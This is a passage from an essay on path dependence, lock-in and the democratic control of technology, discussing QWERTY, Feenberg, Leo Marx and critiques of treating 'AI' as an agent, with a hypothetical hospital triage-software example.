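The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked both the keyboard story and the theory behind it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reported "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they described searching for the Navy report. Several major libraries had no copy, and they finally found one belonging to a group of Dvorak enthusiasts.

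The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. A comparison group of 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved by only 28 percent. But the report compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak typists, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had chosen either group. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard, and Liebowitz and Margolis cite a professor who said that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had run the experiment himself.

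Puffert accepts that David's evidence for a dramatic difference between the layouts was poor. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer give Dvorak's layout an advantage of two to six percent at most, while the design expert Donald Norman puts it at about ten percent. These figures are far too small to support the Navy's ten-day claim. But Liebowitz and Margolis did not refute David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, without showing that any manufacturers did so in the years that mattered.

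Liebowitz and Margolis object on theoretical grounds that people can look ahead. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that whoever owns the better technology has a reason to subsidise early buyers and recover the money later. In the triage example, the owner of B could offer the first type R hospital a little over 2 and the second a little over 0.5. By the third, B would be worth 11 to a type R hospital and A only 10, so subsidies totalling just over 2.5 would secure the entire market.

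This is a strong answer to Arthur's model if the owner of B knows that B will improve faster and can afford to act on it. Arthur assumed that nobody owned the technologies, but companies own triage software and routinely offer discounts on it. However, the owner of A can also offer discounts, and may have more money or a more convincing forecast. Puffert replies that the interesting historical cases usually involve poor foresight, so nobody can tell which technology to back.

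Liebowitz and Margolis also show that an early lead can disappear. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in 1977. VHS cassettes held more tape and could record for longer. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. In a 2009 laboratory experiment described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of participants staying with an inferior product. That result is reassuring about choices in which people can compare the products, but it is weaker evidence about a technology whose rival nobody has developed.

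### When lock-in counts as a failure

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past restricts the present but deny that this is usually a failure. Some early choices last without hurting anyone, such as the rule that clock hands turn clockwise (Arthur mentions a Florentine clock of 1433 whose hands turn the other way). Other choices turn out badly although nobody could have known better when they were made. In their view, a market has failed only if people had a feasible way to reach a better outcome, someone knew about it or could have found out, and they still did not take it. They call such a failure third-degree path dependence and doubt that anyone has documented a case.

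They also argue that keeping QWERTY is efficient if persuading every typist and office to switch together would cost more than the faster typing is worth. Puffert thinks this part of their argument about the keyboard holds.

British coal wagons come closest to the case they asked for. The economist Thorstein Veblen complained about these "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. Peter Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent a year. But collieries and other private firms owned most of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons stayed until the government nationalised both industries after the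 Second World War.

Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the wagons because small deliveries saved coal users money on road haulage and storage. Scott found that few users benefited. Even if he is right, Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that nobody has counted the cost of changing the regulations and the ownership. That answer would make their argument hard to test, because anyone defending a bad arrangement can say that the unmeasured cost of changing it must have been too high.

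Liebowitz and Margolis's standard is sensible for judging whether a market wasted money, but much less useful for judging whether people kept control. Suppose a country adopts a technology without knowing that it is dangerous, and by the time it finds out, it cannot afford to give the technology up. Liebowitz and Margolis would classify this as bad luck, yet the country has lost a choice it once had. Their standard is also little help in judging who bears the losses. Patients who wait longer because their hospital cannot leave a supplier are worse off even if the arrangement saves money overall.

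How often lock-in is severe remains uncertain. Allan Dafoe, who puts more weight on competition, doubts that path dependence is common. The examples so far suggest that early choices often last but often do only modest harm, and that people usually escape the more harmful ones by acting together.

### What would count as lock-in for AI

Jedlička lists lock-in among the social processes that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out, but lock-in could strengthen those accounts as well as complicate them. Its effect depends largely on what people are locked into. One hospital may be unable to leave a particular software company but free to give up AI altogether, while another may change suppliers every year and still be unable to manage without AI.

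Switching costs are the easiest part to measure. They include moving patient records, retraining staff and reconnecting the software to the building's other systems. Lock-in as David described it requires more than high costs. One sign of it is that switching would cost less if others switched too. If every laboratory and ambulance service in the city sends its data in a format that only one supplier's software reads, a hospital that switches by itself must pay to translate everything. If all of them changed format together, each would pay much less.

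Lock-in also differs from competitive pressure, although both can lead a director to say that there was no choice. Suppose the hospital could easily remove its triage software next week, but would then lose patients to faster rivals. Nothing in the hospital's past prevents it from removing the software. The pressure comes from what the rivals are doing now, and it would end if they stopped. With lock-in, the hospital would still have trouble removing the software even if every rival closed.

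Lost skills could produce this second situation. Suppose 30 nurses at the hospital can sort patients unaided, five of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only with the software. In the second year, the hospital can restart the old training with its own staff. After six years, it has nobody left to teach it and must hire from elsewhere. If every hospital in the country has done the same, there may be no one to hire. Unlike QWERTY, which typists' skills kept in place, the software would stay because nurses no longer had the skills to work without it.

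Losing a skill does not always matter. Few engineers regret that they cannot use a slide rule, because calculators do the job better and rarely fail all at once. Unaided triage matters more, because the software can go down when the waiting room is full. Hospitals would also need people who can judge patients independently to notice if the software made systematic mistakes. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, losing this skill would be an avoidable failure if a health ministry knew all this and could cheaply have required a few unaided shifts a month, but did not.

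### Spending commitments and sunk costs

AI developers and cloud companies sign contracts for data centres and electricity that can run for many years. The sums they have promised to spend look like the most obvious sign of lock-in. Whether the contracts lock anyone in depends on whether they create only sunk costs or also an irreversible change.

A sunk cost is money that nobody can get back whether or not they continue, so it is no reason to continue. Irreversibility means that people cannot restore an earlier state of affairs, or can do so only with enormous expense or effort. The two often occur separately. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and then closes it, the money is lost but people can live as they did before. If a hospital accepts free triage software and its nurses forget how to work without it, the hospital may be unable to go back even though it spent nothing.

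Future commitments are not yet sunk in the same way. A company that has signed a firm contract must pay even if it changes its mind, unless it can renegotiate or find someone to take over the contract. But society as a whole has not yet used the electricity or made the chips. If the company pays a penalty to cancel the order, money moves from one firm to another, and the factory can make something else.

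Contracts can still lead owners to keep running AI systems they regret. Suppose a firm owes $100 million a year on a data centre lease, and the centre earns $60 million a year after power and staff costs. The firm loses $40 million a year by keeping the centre open but would lose $100 million by closing it, so the centre stays open. Bankruptcy might not close it either, since a new owner who paid little for the centre could run it at a profit. But the firm has no reason to renew the lease on the same terms. Puffert calls the persistence of durable equipment the most trivial form of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railway track.

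The commitments could have a longer-lasting effect through politics. Companies that have promised to spend large sums have a strong motive to resist rules that would reduce demand for AI, and so do their lenders and the towns that depend on their taxes. This is momentum in Hughes's sense, and it might lead a government to let firms replace old equipment instead of retiring it. A government that wants to keep the option of slowing down would generally find it cheaper to act when leases expire and chips need replacing than in the middle of a contract. It would also need hospitals and other institutions to be able to work with less AI by then.

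## Feenberg's case for democratic control of technical design, 1991 onward

Andrew Feenberg built a philosophy of technology on the possibility that people who depend on a technology may still be able to get it changed. A hospital that cannot do without its triage software, for example, might still get the supplier to change it. Feenberg wrote his doctorate under Marcuse. In May 1968 he joined the protests in Paris, where informal networks took over basic services such as food distribution for a few weeks. Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Technical politics*, a sympathetic but critical study of Feenberg's work, calls those events an article of faith for him. Marcuse had hoped that a new generation of technologists would redesign technology to serve better ends, while Feenberg thought that ordinary users and citizens could bring this about.

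### Taking technology or leaving it

In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg divides existing theories into two kinds and proposes a third. Instrumental theories treat technology as a neutral tool. People who call it neutral usually mean that it can serve any purpose, works equally well under any political system, rests on facts that are true everywhere, and can be judged by the same standard of efficiency everywhere. On this view, a society that wants clean air or safer work must give up some efficiency to get it.

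In the substantive theories of Ellul and Heidegger, technology imposes its own values. Feenberg thinks this view is more believable than its critics allow, and gives the example of fast food. Someone who judges a meal only by how quickly it provides nourishment will see nothing wrong with fast food. But a family that gives up dinner together has also made a cultural choice, probably without noticing.

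Feenberg objects that both kinds of theory leave people with a "take it or leave it" choice, in which they can use more or less of a technology but can't change what it is. He considers pre-war Japan and the Soviet Union, which tried to use Western technology to serve their own values. Both came to closely resemble the industrial societies they had meant to surpass. A substantivist would conclude that only one kind of industrial civilisation is possible. Feenberg answers that both governments needed a strong state to keep Western influence out, and that such a state could survive only by using the authoritarian methods that came with the machinery. Neither country had tried democratic control. That is a fair answer, but it also means he has no example of a whole country where democratic control worked.

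Feenberg's critical theory holds that technology carries values, but that people build them in through design and can replace them by designing it differently. An essay in Boston Review (2024) criticizes arguments over AI on similar grounds. "Realists" accept AI's present form as more or less the only feasible one, while "refuseniks" denounce AI as irredeemable. The essay argues that both sides reify AI and hardly consider what else it could be.

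### How interests get into a specification

Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization*, first published in 1992, starts from the constructivist finding that engineers usually have more than one workable solution to a problem. Efficiency alone cannot determine which one they choose.

Suppose the hospital's triage software estimates each patient's chance of needing urgent care, and its makers have to decide how high that chance must be before a patient goes to the front of the queue. Out of 1,000 patients, a high threshold might send 100 to the front and miss six who needed urgent care. A low threshold might send 180 to the front and miss only two, but everyone else would wait longer. Both settings work, but to say which is more efficient, someone has to decide how much extra waiting is acceptable to catch four more emergencies, which isn't an engineering question.

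Somebody still makes the decision, and it becomes part of the specification. Feenberg calls the result a technical code, which he defines as "the realization of an interest in a technically coherent solution" (quoted in Kirkpatrick). The interest is then hard to see. A nurse using the software sees a recommendation and may not know that it depends on a threshold that could be disputed.

Feenberg uses the assembly line as his example, citing Braverman and Noble in support. An assembly line sets the workers' pace and reduces the skill they need. It therefore raises output where managers have to control people who have no stake in the firm. He argues that an assembly line would not look like progress in a cooperative whose members had their own reasons to work hard.

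People the designers left out can reopen the code by demanding that it take account of their interests. Feenberg admits that meeting such demands often costs money at first, but he thinks engineers can usually find a design that satisfies both sides, as the electric car does for commuters and environmentalists. In the triage example, better software might send only 120 patients to the front and miss two. Feenberg calls this kind of change democratic rationalization, in deliberate opposition to Max Weber, who associated rationalization with an "iron cage" of bureaucratic control.

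Feenberg generalises from a handful of cases when he claims that better designs can usually be found. Even if he is right, improved software would still have a threshold, and people would still disagree about where to set it.

### Child labour, boilers, Minitel and AIDS trials

In 1844, Britain's Parliament debated a bill to limit the working hours of women and children. Factory owners said that their machines required child workers. Sir James Graham warned that in the "close race of competition" with foreign manufacturers, a shorter working day would be fatal. Parliament limited hours, and the predicted ruin did not follow. Children eventually left the factories and went to school, and engineers began to design machines for the more skilled and disciplined workers those children became.

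Feenberg compresses a long history here, since the 1844 act still allowed children to work half days. He also accepts that factory work became more intense. Still, Graham made the hospital director's argument about a whole country, and he was wrong. His mistake doesn't prove that every such warning is false, since Britain was the world's leading industrial power and its manufacturers may have had more room for reform than weaker competitors would.

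Steamboat boilers were the first technology that the United States regulated. After several deadly explosions in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to make boilers safer. The Franklin Institute sent Congress a detailed report in 1837, but boilermakers and shipowners resisted. Passengers kept boarding the boats, and the owners took this as a sign of confidence. Congress did not pass effective laws until 1852, after about 5,000 people had died in steamboat accidents. Once the law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves, the accident rate fell sharply.

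The law changed the specification itself by outlawing thin-walled boilers, which had been a cheaper option. Careful owners no longer had to compete with careless ones who saved money on iron. Feenberg says that people soon stopped seeing thick walls as an added expense for safety and came to see them as part of what a boiler is. That is probably true, though thick walls still cost owners more.

The French case involved no disaster. France's telephone company designed a home terminal, the Minitel, to give its customers access to databases. It feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. Some users concluded that they should be able to talk to each other on it, and many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, company and sex. Users had turned an information service into a messaging service,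 which its engineers had not intended.

Doctors could not cure AIDS, and many patients wanted to try experimental drugs, but regulations meant to protect patients kept most of them out of clinical trials. Patients campaigned successfully to change the rules and widen access, which gave them more say over how much risk to take. Feenberg adds that the reform restored part of medicine's caring role, because a trial is one way for doctors to look after people they cannot yet cure.

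### Seeing the harm and reaching the designers

Most of the people who won these changes could see what was wrong and knew whom to blame. Anyone could recognise a boiler explosion without expert help. AIDS patients knew which treatments they were being denied, and they could organise quickly because gay-rights networks already existed when the epidemic began. The Minitel's users changed the network by using it, and Feenberg describes no opponent who stood to lose.

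The factory children won with the help of Lord Ashley, who spoke for them in Parliament from mixed motives. He worried about children's "tender frames", but he was also outraged that women workers were forming clubs and meeting to drink, sing and smoke. An excluded group may sometimes get a better design because a powerful ally wants it for other reasons.

Emergency patients would struggle to do what AIDS patients did. Someone who waits an extra hour cannot tell whether the software misjudged the case or the department was busy. Patients usually spend one night in the waiting room, then go home and never meet again. Nurses are better placed because they see many patients and already know each other. But their hospital may be one of hundreds that use the product, and the supplier may refuse to change it for one customer.

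Timing is another difficulty. Feenberg later acknowledged that the public almost always makes its demands after a technology is in use, which is when Collingridge expected change to be slow and expensive. The steamboat laws, for example, took 36 years. Feenberg also chose cases in which people succeeded, so his examples show that users and citizens can change a design but not how often they do.

### Whether reform leaves the system intact

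A substantivist can accept everything Feenberg says about boilers and still object that safer boilers don't solve the underlying problem, which for Heidegger is the modern habit of treating the whole world, including people, as raw material. Feenberg answers that Heidegger's view is too abstract to distinguish a good technology from a terrible one. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Someone who takes that position has no advice for engineers and can only tell people to change their attitude to the same machines.

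This reply is less effective against the Frankfurt School, the group of German Marxists to which Marcuse belonged, because their objection was a prediction. Kirkpatrick explains that they expected the system to turn any successful intervention into something to sell and bring it back under control. In *Critical Constructivism*, a later defence of his position, Feenberg describes something very similar happening to the internet. People had used it to answer the mass media, but then a few large corporations took control, redesigned it to harvest personal data and made much of it "into just another propaganda apparatus".

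But the boiler standards and the ban on child labour lasted. One likely reason is that they were laws binding every firm, whereas people who find a new use for a company's network depend on the company to keep allowing it.

Kirkpatrick agrees that popular interventions can improve people's lives but doubts that they add up to the new kind of industrial society Feenberg hopes for. The people involved may want different things, and some want bad ones. Vaccine sceptics also challenge experts, and Kirkpatrick suggests that they may have contributed to measles epidemics in Europe and North America. Democratic countries can abuse technology too, and Kirkpatrick cites Sweden, which practised eugenics as late as the 1970s.

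Kirkpatrick's other main objection concerns people who never take part. Women and some ethnic minorities are under-represented in technical professions, and some people decide early in life that technology is "not for them". Feenberg attributes their exclusion mainly to biased designs, but Kirkpatrick thinks this explanation overlooks the many social causes. Feenberg's theory is most useful to people who are already organised, although he is trying to help those who are excluded.

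### The later defence

In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg concedes that the public sometimes gets things wrong, and calls the anti-vaccination movement dangerous. He says a useful challenge to experts must identify a real problem that someone can solve. His example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents noticed the colour and smell of their water, and a scientist helping them tested it and found lead. The residents could not have identified the lead on their own, but without their complaints the scientist might have had no reason to test the water.

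Feenberg also answers critics who find him too optimistic. He argues that when a protest succeeds, engineers build the result into their standards and people forget that anyone fought for it, while failures stay in the news and come to seem typical. This is plausible, but failed campaigns are forgotten too, and nobody campaigns about a harm that nobody has noticed. Feenberg expects a proper history of public interventions to support him. Without one, we can't say whether his cases are typical.

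The defence also gives more weight to structure than his examples do. Feenberg calls managers' freedom to make technical decisions without consulting the people affected "operational autonomy", and says that each new constraint on business reduces it to some degree. Like Marx, he holds that market pressure forces capitalists, whatever their motives, to act in certain ways or go out of business. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could accept most of that. Feenberg avoids determinism because he thinks people could create other structures, under which firms could behave differently without going out of business. But if competition is as strong as he says, users who persuade one firm to change its design will gain little until its rivals have to do the same.

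### Users and workers facing AI systems

Some recent proposals for AI are close to Feenberg's. *Participatory AI* (2025) argues that affected communities should help to design AI, and points out that AI systems "are not designed once and for all", because data shape them and they evolve through use. If so, people may have more opportunities to change an AI system than they had with an iron boiler. The paper's five case studies illustrate its framework and are not meant to test whether participation works.

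*Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) draws directly on Marcuse's criticism of technology, using it during the design process to challenge the assumptions behind current AI tools. Involving workers this early avoids the delay Collingridge worried about. But helping to design a new tool gives freelancers no power over the systems their platforms already use.

In *When is AI democratic?*, Nasi (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which AI is democratic when it helps redistribute power instead of centralising it. Nasi applies this both to how people make an AI system and to what it does in use. By this standard, triage software that nurses helped design could still be undemocratic if managers used its records to rank the nurses by speed.

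Neff (2025) argues in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that AI has "inherent tendencies toward centralization and control". Feenberg would probably object to the word "inherent", since he blames corporate ownership for the same pattern on the internet. Researchers could test this by checking whether AI systems with other owners, such as a nurses' cooperative or a public hospital, centralise power less.

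A dispute at Efood, a Greek delivery platform, is closer to Feenberg's own cases because it involved a system already in use. *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle* describes how workers there took collective action against AI-powered algorithmic management, in which software directs and supervises people's work. The paper compares this software to Taylor's methods because employers use it to intensify work and separate planning from doing. It concludes that workers can influence how firms deploy AI.

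The Efood workers met some of the conditions that helped Feenberg's reformers. They felt the effects of the software every working day, they organised, and they could direct their demands at a company that decided how to use it. They were worse off in that, as the paper notes, employers want this kind of decision-making to be opaque, so a worker may know that a shift went badly without knowing which rule was responsible.

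Getting a company to negotiate is also easier than getting it to change its software. An employer might offer better pay or contracts and leave the program as it was. A dispute like this would change the technical code only if it altered a rule in the system, such as how the software assigns orders or scores couriers. The metalworkers at Kongsberg had to bring in their own computing experts before they could bargain about such details.

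## Treating "technology" and "AI" as agents, 1997 onward

In *Technology* (1997), Leo Marx, a historian of American culture at MIT, called it hazardous to use "technology" as a singular noun with an active verb, as in "Technology is changing the way we live". He objected to this usage, rather than to machines, because it suggests that something other than people determines events. For example, a manager who tells workers that technology is transforming their industry doesn't identify anyone they can bargain with.

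### How "technology" replaced "the mechanic arts"

The word "technology" entered English in the seventeenth century, when it meant the study of practical crafts or a book about them. People called the crafts and machines themselves "the mechanic arts" or "the useful arts". Jacob Bigelow of Harvard put "Technology" in the title of a book in 1829, but when he republished it in 1840 he called it *The Useful Arts*. In a revised version of the essay, Leo Marx (2010) notes that Arnold Toynbee used only the older vocabulary in his 1880–81 lectures on the Industrial Revolution. Thorstein Veblen and a few other American writers, following German usage, began using "technology" in its present sense around 1900, but that sense became popular only in the 1930s.

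Leo Marx thinks the older terms failed partly because they no longer fit new inventions. A spinning jenny was a single machine, but a railway needed locomotives, track, telegraphers, standard time zones and a company that could raise a great deal of money. "Machine" was too narrow a word for all that, and "technology" was vague enough to cover it. "Technology" was also more respectable, because people associated it with universities and laboratories, whereas "mechanic arts" brought to mind men with dirty hands at a workbench.

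Ideas about progress had changed too. Benjamin Franklin refused a patent on his stove because he thought inventions should serve the public, and he and Thomas Jefferson valued machinery as a means to a freer and more just society. In 1847 Senator Daniel Webster, whose most important constituents included factory owners and financiers, treated the railway itself as progress in a speech opening a stretch of line in New Hampshire. At about the same time, Henry Thoreau complained that such inventions were "but improved means to an unimproved end".

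This history explains why people adopted the word "technology", but it also counts slightly against Leo Marx's warning about it. If a railway was much more than its locomotives, people needed a name for the whole system.

### From a vague noun to a cause

The term "car technology" has unclear boundaries. It covers the engine and presumably the assembly line, but it may also cover the dealers, the roads and the oil industry. Leo Marx compares estimating the "impact" of car technology on American society to estimating the impact of the bone structure on the human body.

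The word "technology" is so broad that it is easy to reify, or treat as a thing. People picture an object to make it less vague. They think of transport technology as cars and aeroplanes, and forget about the people who own them. Most technologies in a capitalist economy are private property, so owners, managers and officials make the important decisions about them. Leo Marx thinks that citizens who credit those decisions to technology feel increasingly powerless, leave the choices to others, and judge the results by efficiency instead of by moral or political standards.

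His main example is a textbook's claim that the cotton-picking machine transformed Southern farming and "set off the Great Migration" of black farm workers to Northern cities. He objects that this treats a machine as the cause and draws attention away from the economic and political relations behind the upheaval. A writer who mentioned the planters would have to ask when they bought the machines. The date matters because black workers had been leaving the South in large numbers since the First World War, decades before mechanical pickers were common.

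Leo Marx treats two objections of different strength as one. He writes that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen," which is plausible if "technology" means every tool and method people have, but less plausible for a single machine. Planters who bought a mechanical picker could do without workers they had previously needed, so the machine made a difference regardless of who owned it. A cause also does not have to be an agent. People can say that a drought drove farmers off their land without attributing any intent to it.

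He also offers little evidence that this phrasing does political harm. He made what he calls an unscientific survey of public discourse and found items such as a *New York Times Magazine* issue on "What Technology Is Doing to Us". The survey shows that the phrasing was common, but not that it made readers passive.

### The same charge against "AI"

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) makes a similar complaint about AI in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*. She observes that people argue fiercely over AI but rarely over whether it is a thing. Two doctors who disagree about whether AI will rescue or ruin medicine agree that there is an "it" with the power to do either. Suchman argues that such quarrels strengthen this assumption, and that a settled idea of AI encourages more investment in the techniques sold under that name. She doesn't deny that the techniques exist, but she wants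 critics to be specific about what they are, where people use them and what effects they have.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry for STS scholars, arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 funding proposal that bundled several kinds of research. It now covers chatbots, chess programs, software that predicts protein shapes, and products marketed as able to recognise criminals by their faces. Bender argues that grouping these systems under one name helps salespeople, because a fluent chatbot lends credibility to systems that have little in common with it. At the hypothetical hospital, the director might trust a triage product because a chatbot had explained a blood test well.

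Bender also says that these systems are all separate and purpose-built, which no longer describes the leading ones well. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software and operate a web browser, so someone who says "it can do all these things" may be talking about one system. Calling that system "AI" still leaves out its name and owner.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, coins the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of calling anything digital AI, and cites a German report which found that public authorities often called conventional software AI. Even people who want to restrain AI may reinforce the idea that it is one thing. Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty*, argue that appeals for regulation present AI as "a singular, autonomous force" when they name no actors and don't distinguish between types of system.

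In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) analysed 31 texts about AI by influential commentators, most from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found many passages that described AI as about to escape control and people as able only to react. In others, writers promised that people would manage the danger, but didn't admit responsibility for creating it. The researchers put the congressional testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in this second group. Altman said that government and industry could manage the risks together.

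One of their examples doesn't fit the charge well. They quote the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments, which describes AI laboratories as in an "out-of-control race". The laboratories are the agents in that phrase, and the letter asked them to stop. Its signatories evidently thought people could still act after losing control of a technology. The study also examined hand-picked texts, not their readers, so like Leo Marx's survey it cannot show whether the language makes anyone more resigned.

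### A substitution test

Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, turned this kind of criticism into a rule for her staff. In *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022), she announced that the centre would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Staff would describe each technology as specifically as they could, identify anything they couldn't find out because a company or government kept it secret, name the companies responsible, and credit actions to people, never to the technology. For example, instead of writing that states use AI to check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits, they would write that states have contracts with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software.

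Readers can use the same rules to test other people's claims by replacing "AI" or "technology" with the people, firms and systems involved, then comparing the two versions. If nobody can name those involved, the original claim may have been a guess. The abstract noun was useful if the new version is true but leaves out something important.

The sentence "AI will displace workers" can be rewritten to name the people who make the decisions. Suppose a country has 100 hospitals with ten triage nurses each. Sixty hospitals buy triage software, and 20 of those then cut three nursing posts each. The sentence becomes "Directors at 20 hospitals bought triage software and cut 60 of the country's 1,000 triage posts." This version no longer makes the job losses sound inevitable. It also separates buying the software from cutting the posts, which raises the question of why the other 40 directors bought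 the software but cut no posts.

The rewritten sentence is about the past, but the original was a forecast, and nobody can list the directors who will cut posts in five years. A better replacement would be "Hospitals that can handle the same number of patients with fewer nurses will usually cut posts." This is still general, but it says who acts and under what conditions, and the 40 hospitals are evidence against it. "Displace" may need replacing too. According to Bender, translators' usual work disappeared after ChatGPT came out, and they were offered work correcting machine translations instead, which paid less but wasn't correspondingly easier. Someone who counted only lost jobs would miss what the translators' clients had done.

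**"AI is taking over decisions."** People have usually handed these decisions over, but "taking over" suggests that they were seized. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli on a woman who loses a job because a sexist AI system rejects her application. Rafanelli points out that the woman is subject to the power of the people who wrote the code and of those who chose to use it on her. The rewritten sentence might be "This employer lets software from this firm reject applicants before anyone reads their letters", which identifies two organisations the woman can complain to.

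A longer list of names can make responsibility harder to settle. Bender describes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people build, buy and use a system that it is hard to hold any of them accountable. In the hospital's case, the list would include the supplier's engineers, the director, whoever wrote the rule on overriding a recommendation, and the nurse on duty. The test identifies these people but not how much blame each deserves.

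Naming the people involved, instead of "AI", can also miss a gradual change. Suppose a hospital's nurses override 20 of every 100 software recommendations in the first year and two in the fifth. No single person decided this. The software might have improved, or the nurses might have stopped checking, and an accurate list of individual decisions would not reveal the change. The most informative replacement here includes a rate as well as names: "Nurses at this hospital now overrule the software a tenth as often as they did four years ago."

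A woman asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through other software, to order a new pump for her dishwasher, and it orders one for a different dishwasher model. "The agent bought the wrong item" describes this more accurately than "OpenAI bought the wrong item" or "I bought the wrong item". The sentence about OpenAI is false, because nobody at the company chose a pump or knew that she wanted one. "I bought the wrong item" is true in the sense that she paid for the pump, but she never saw it before it arrived.

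### When a system is the right subject

Tucker's rule against crediting actions to technology worked well in 2022 for face-matching software, which produced a result for an official to act on. It works less well for products such as Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, which can send email and make purchases through a user's connected accounts. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working while its user is away. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes them as completing tasks proactively. When a Dot places an order that nobody specified in detail, "the Dot placed the order" literally describes what happened.

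Rehak would disagree. He argues that AI systems have no agency because agency requires intentions of one's own, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, whereas people set an AI system's goals. That may be a good reason to deny that a Dot is responsible for a purchase, but it does not show that someone else made the purchase. When a human assistant buys a pump on instructions, the goal also comes from someone else, and we still say that the assistant bought it.

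*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for the campaign group EPIC, argues that it is inaccurate to say generative AI learns, thinks or decides, and that doing so helps large technology companies control the debate over regulation. "Bought" and "sent" are safer verbs than "wanted", because a shop's records can show whether something was bought or sent but not whether the Dot wanted a cheaper pump.

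Naming the system also doesn't excuse the people around it. According to Keverenge, Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, so an investigator looking into the pump would want to know whether the woman approved the order and whether the request showed her the model number. If it didn't, the fault may lie with whoever designed the approval screen, and a full account would attribute the purchase to the Dot and the missing information to OpenAI. How much blame the company deserves also depends on how far it determines what such a system does.

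None of this makes "AI bought the wrong pump" literally true. The Dot had an account and placed an order at a particular time. AI as a whole, which includes chess programs and spam filters, has no account and no procedure by which one system's action could count as an action of them all. A large group of agents might be a proper subject if they acted through a shared procedure, or if one company's update changed how all of them behaved. Even then, an accurate sentence would name that group or that company's model, because the other systems people call AI would have had no part in the action.

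### Markets, states and other abstract nouns

Leo Marx's argument against the word "technology" seems too broad, since it would also count against "the market" and "the state", which historians and social scientists use constantly and could hardly do without. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Technology?*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, agrees with him that "technology" invites evasion but is reluctant to give it up, asking whether we must "name every leaf" because the word "leaves" obscures their variety. The post's defence of the word draws partly on Winner, who saw its confused use as a sign that language had not kept up with events. The post also argues that people can use a word meaningfully without defining it.

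Those who want to replace the term "AI" have found this difficult. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) recommends "automated systems" as an umbrella term because it considers "AI" a marketing label. "Automated systems" sounds less impressive but is about as vague, since it covers fingerprint readers, navigation apps and emotion-recognition software. Bender's entry still uses "AI" in section headings such as "AI is an ideology", although she could reply that she is describing how people use the term.

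Treating "the state" as an agent is easier to defend than treating "AI" as one. When a health minister signs an order closing a hospital, the signature is legally an act of the state, so "the state closed the hospital" is literally true, though it may still leave out which minister wanted the closure and why. "AI" cannot act in this way because it has no official whose acts legally count as its own.

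"The market" is a closer comparison. Suppose the price of bread rises by a tenth after a bad harvest and someone says that the market raised it. A market doesn't make decisions, but the speaker can explain what happened. Flour became more expensive, bakers who kept their old prices lost money, and one after another they charged more. A different set of bakers would probably have done the same, so naming them would add little. The sentence is acceptable shorthand because someone can say what the people did, why their actions added up to this result, and what would have prevented it. If the country's three largest bakers had instead agreed on the new price, "the market raised it" would hide the agreement from readers who needed to know about it.

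"AI" can be shorthand in the same way. "AI has reduced translators' pay" is a reasonable thing to say if the speaker can explain what clients and agencies did and why most of them did it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that a chatbot's users seem to be dealing with a machine but are really dealing with "an assemblage of people", though it adds that such illusions are common in modern life. Someone who buys a loaf of bread is also dealing with farmers and lorry drivers without thinking about them.

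Readers therefore need facts beyond a sentence's grammar to tell whether the shorthand conceals anything. If a hospital director says that AI is changing emergency care across the city, a listener can ask which hospitals bought which products and what would have happened to one that refused. The listener might learn that any director would have bought the software, or that one company owns both rival hospitals and its chief executive chose the software for both.

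## Competition as the explanation for technology's apparent autonomy, 2015 to 2025

In a 2015 article, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that people seem to follow technology because societies that refuse a powerful technology tend to lose out to societies that adopt it. He called this theory military–economic adaptationism. It relies on competition between groups of people and doesn't require machines to have a will of their own. It is reasonable to say that the market raised the price of bread if the speaker can explain what the bakers did and why, and Dafoe tried to give the same kind of explanation for "technology".

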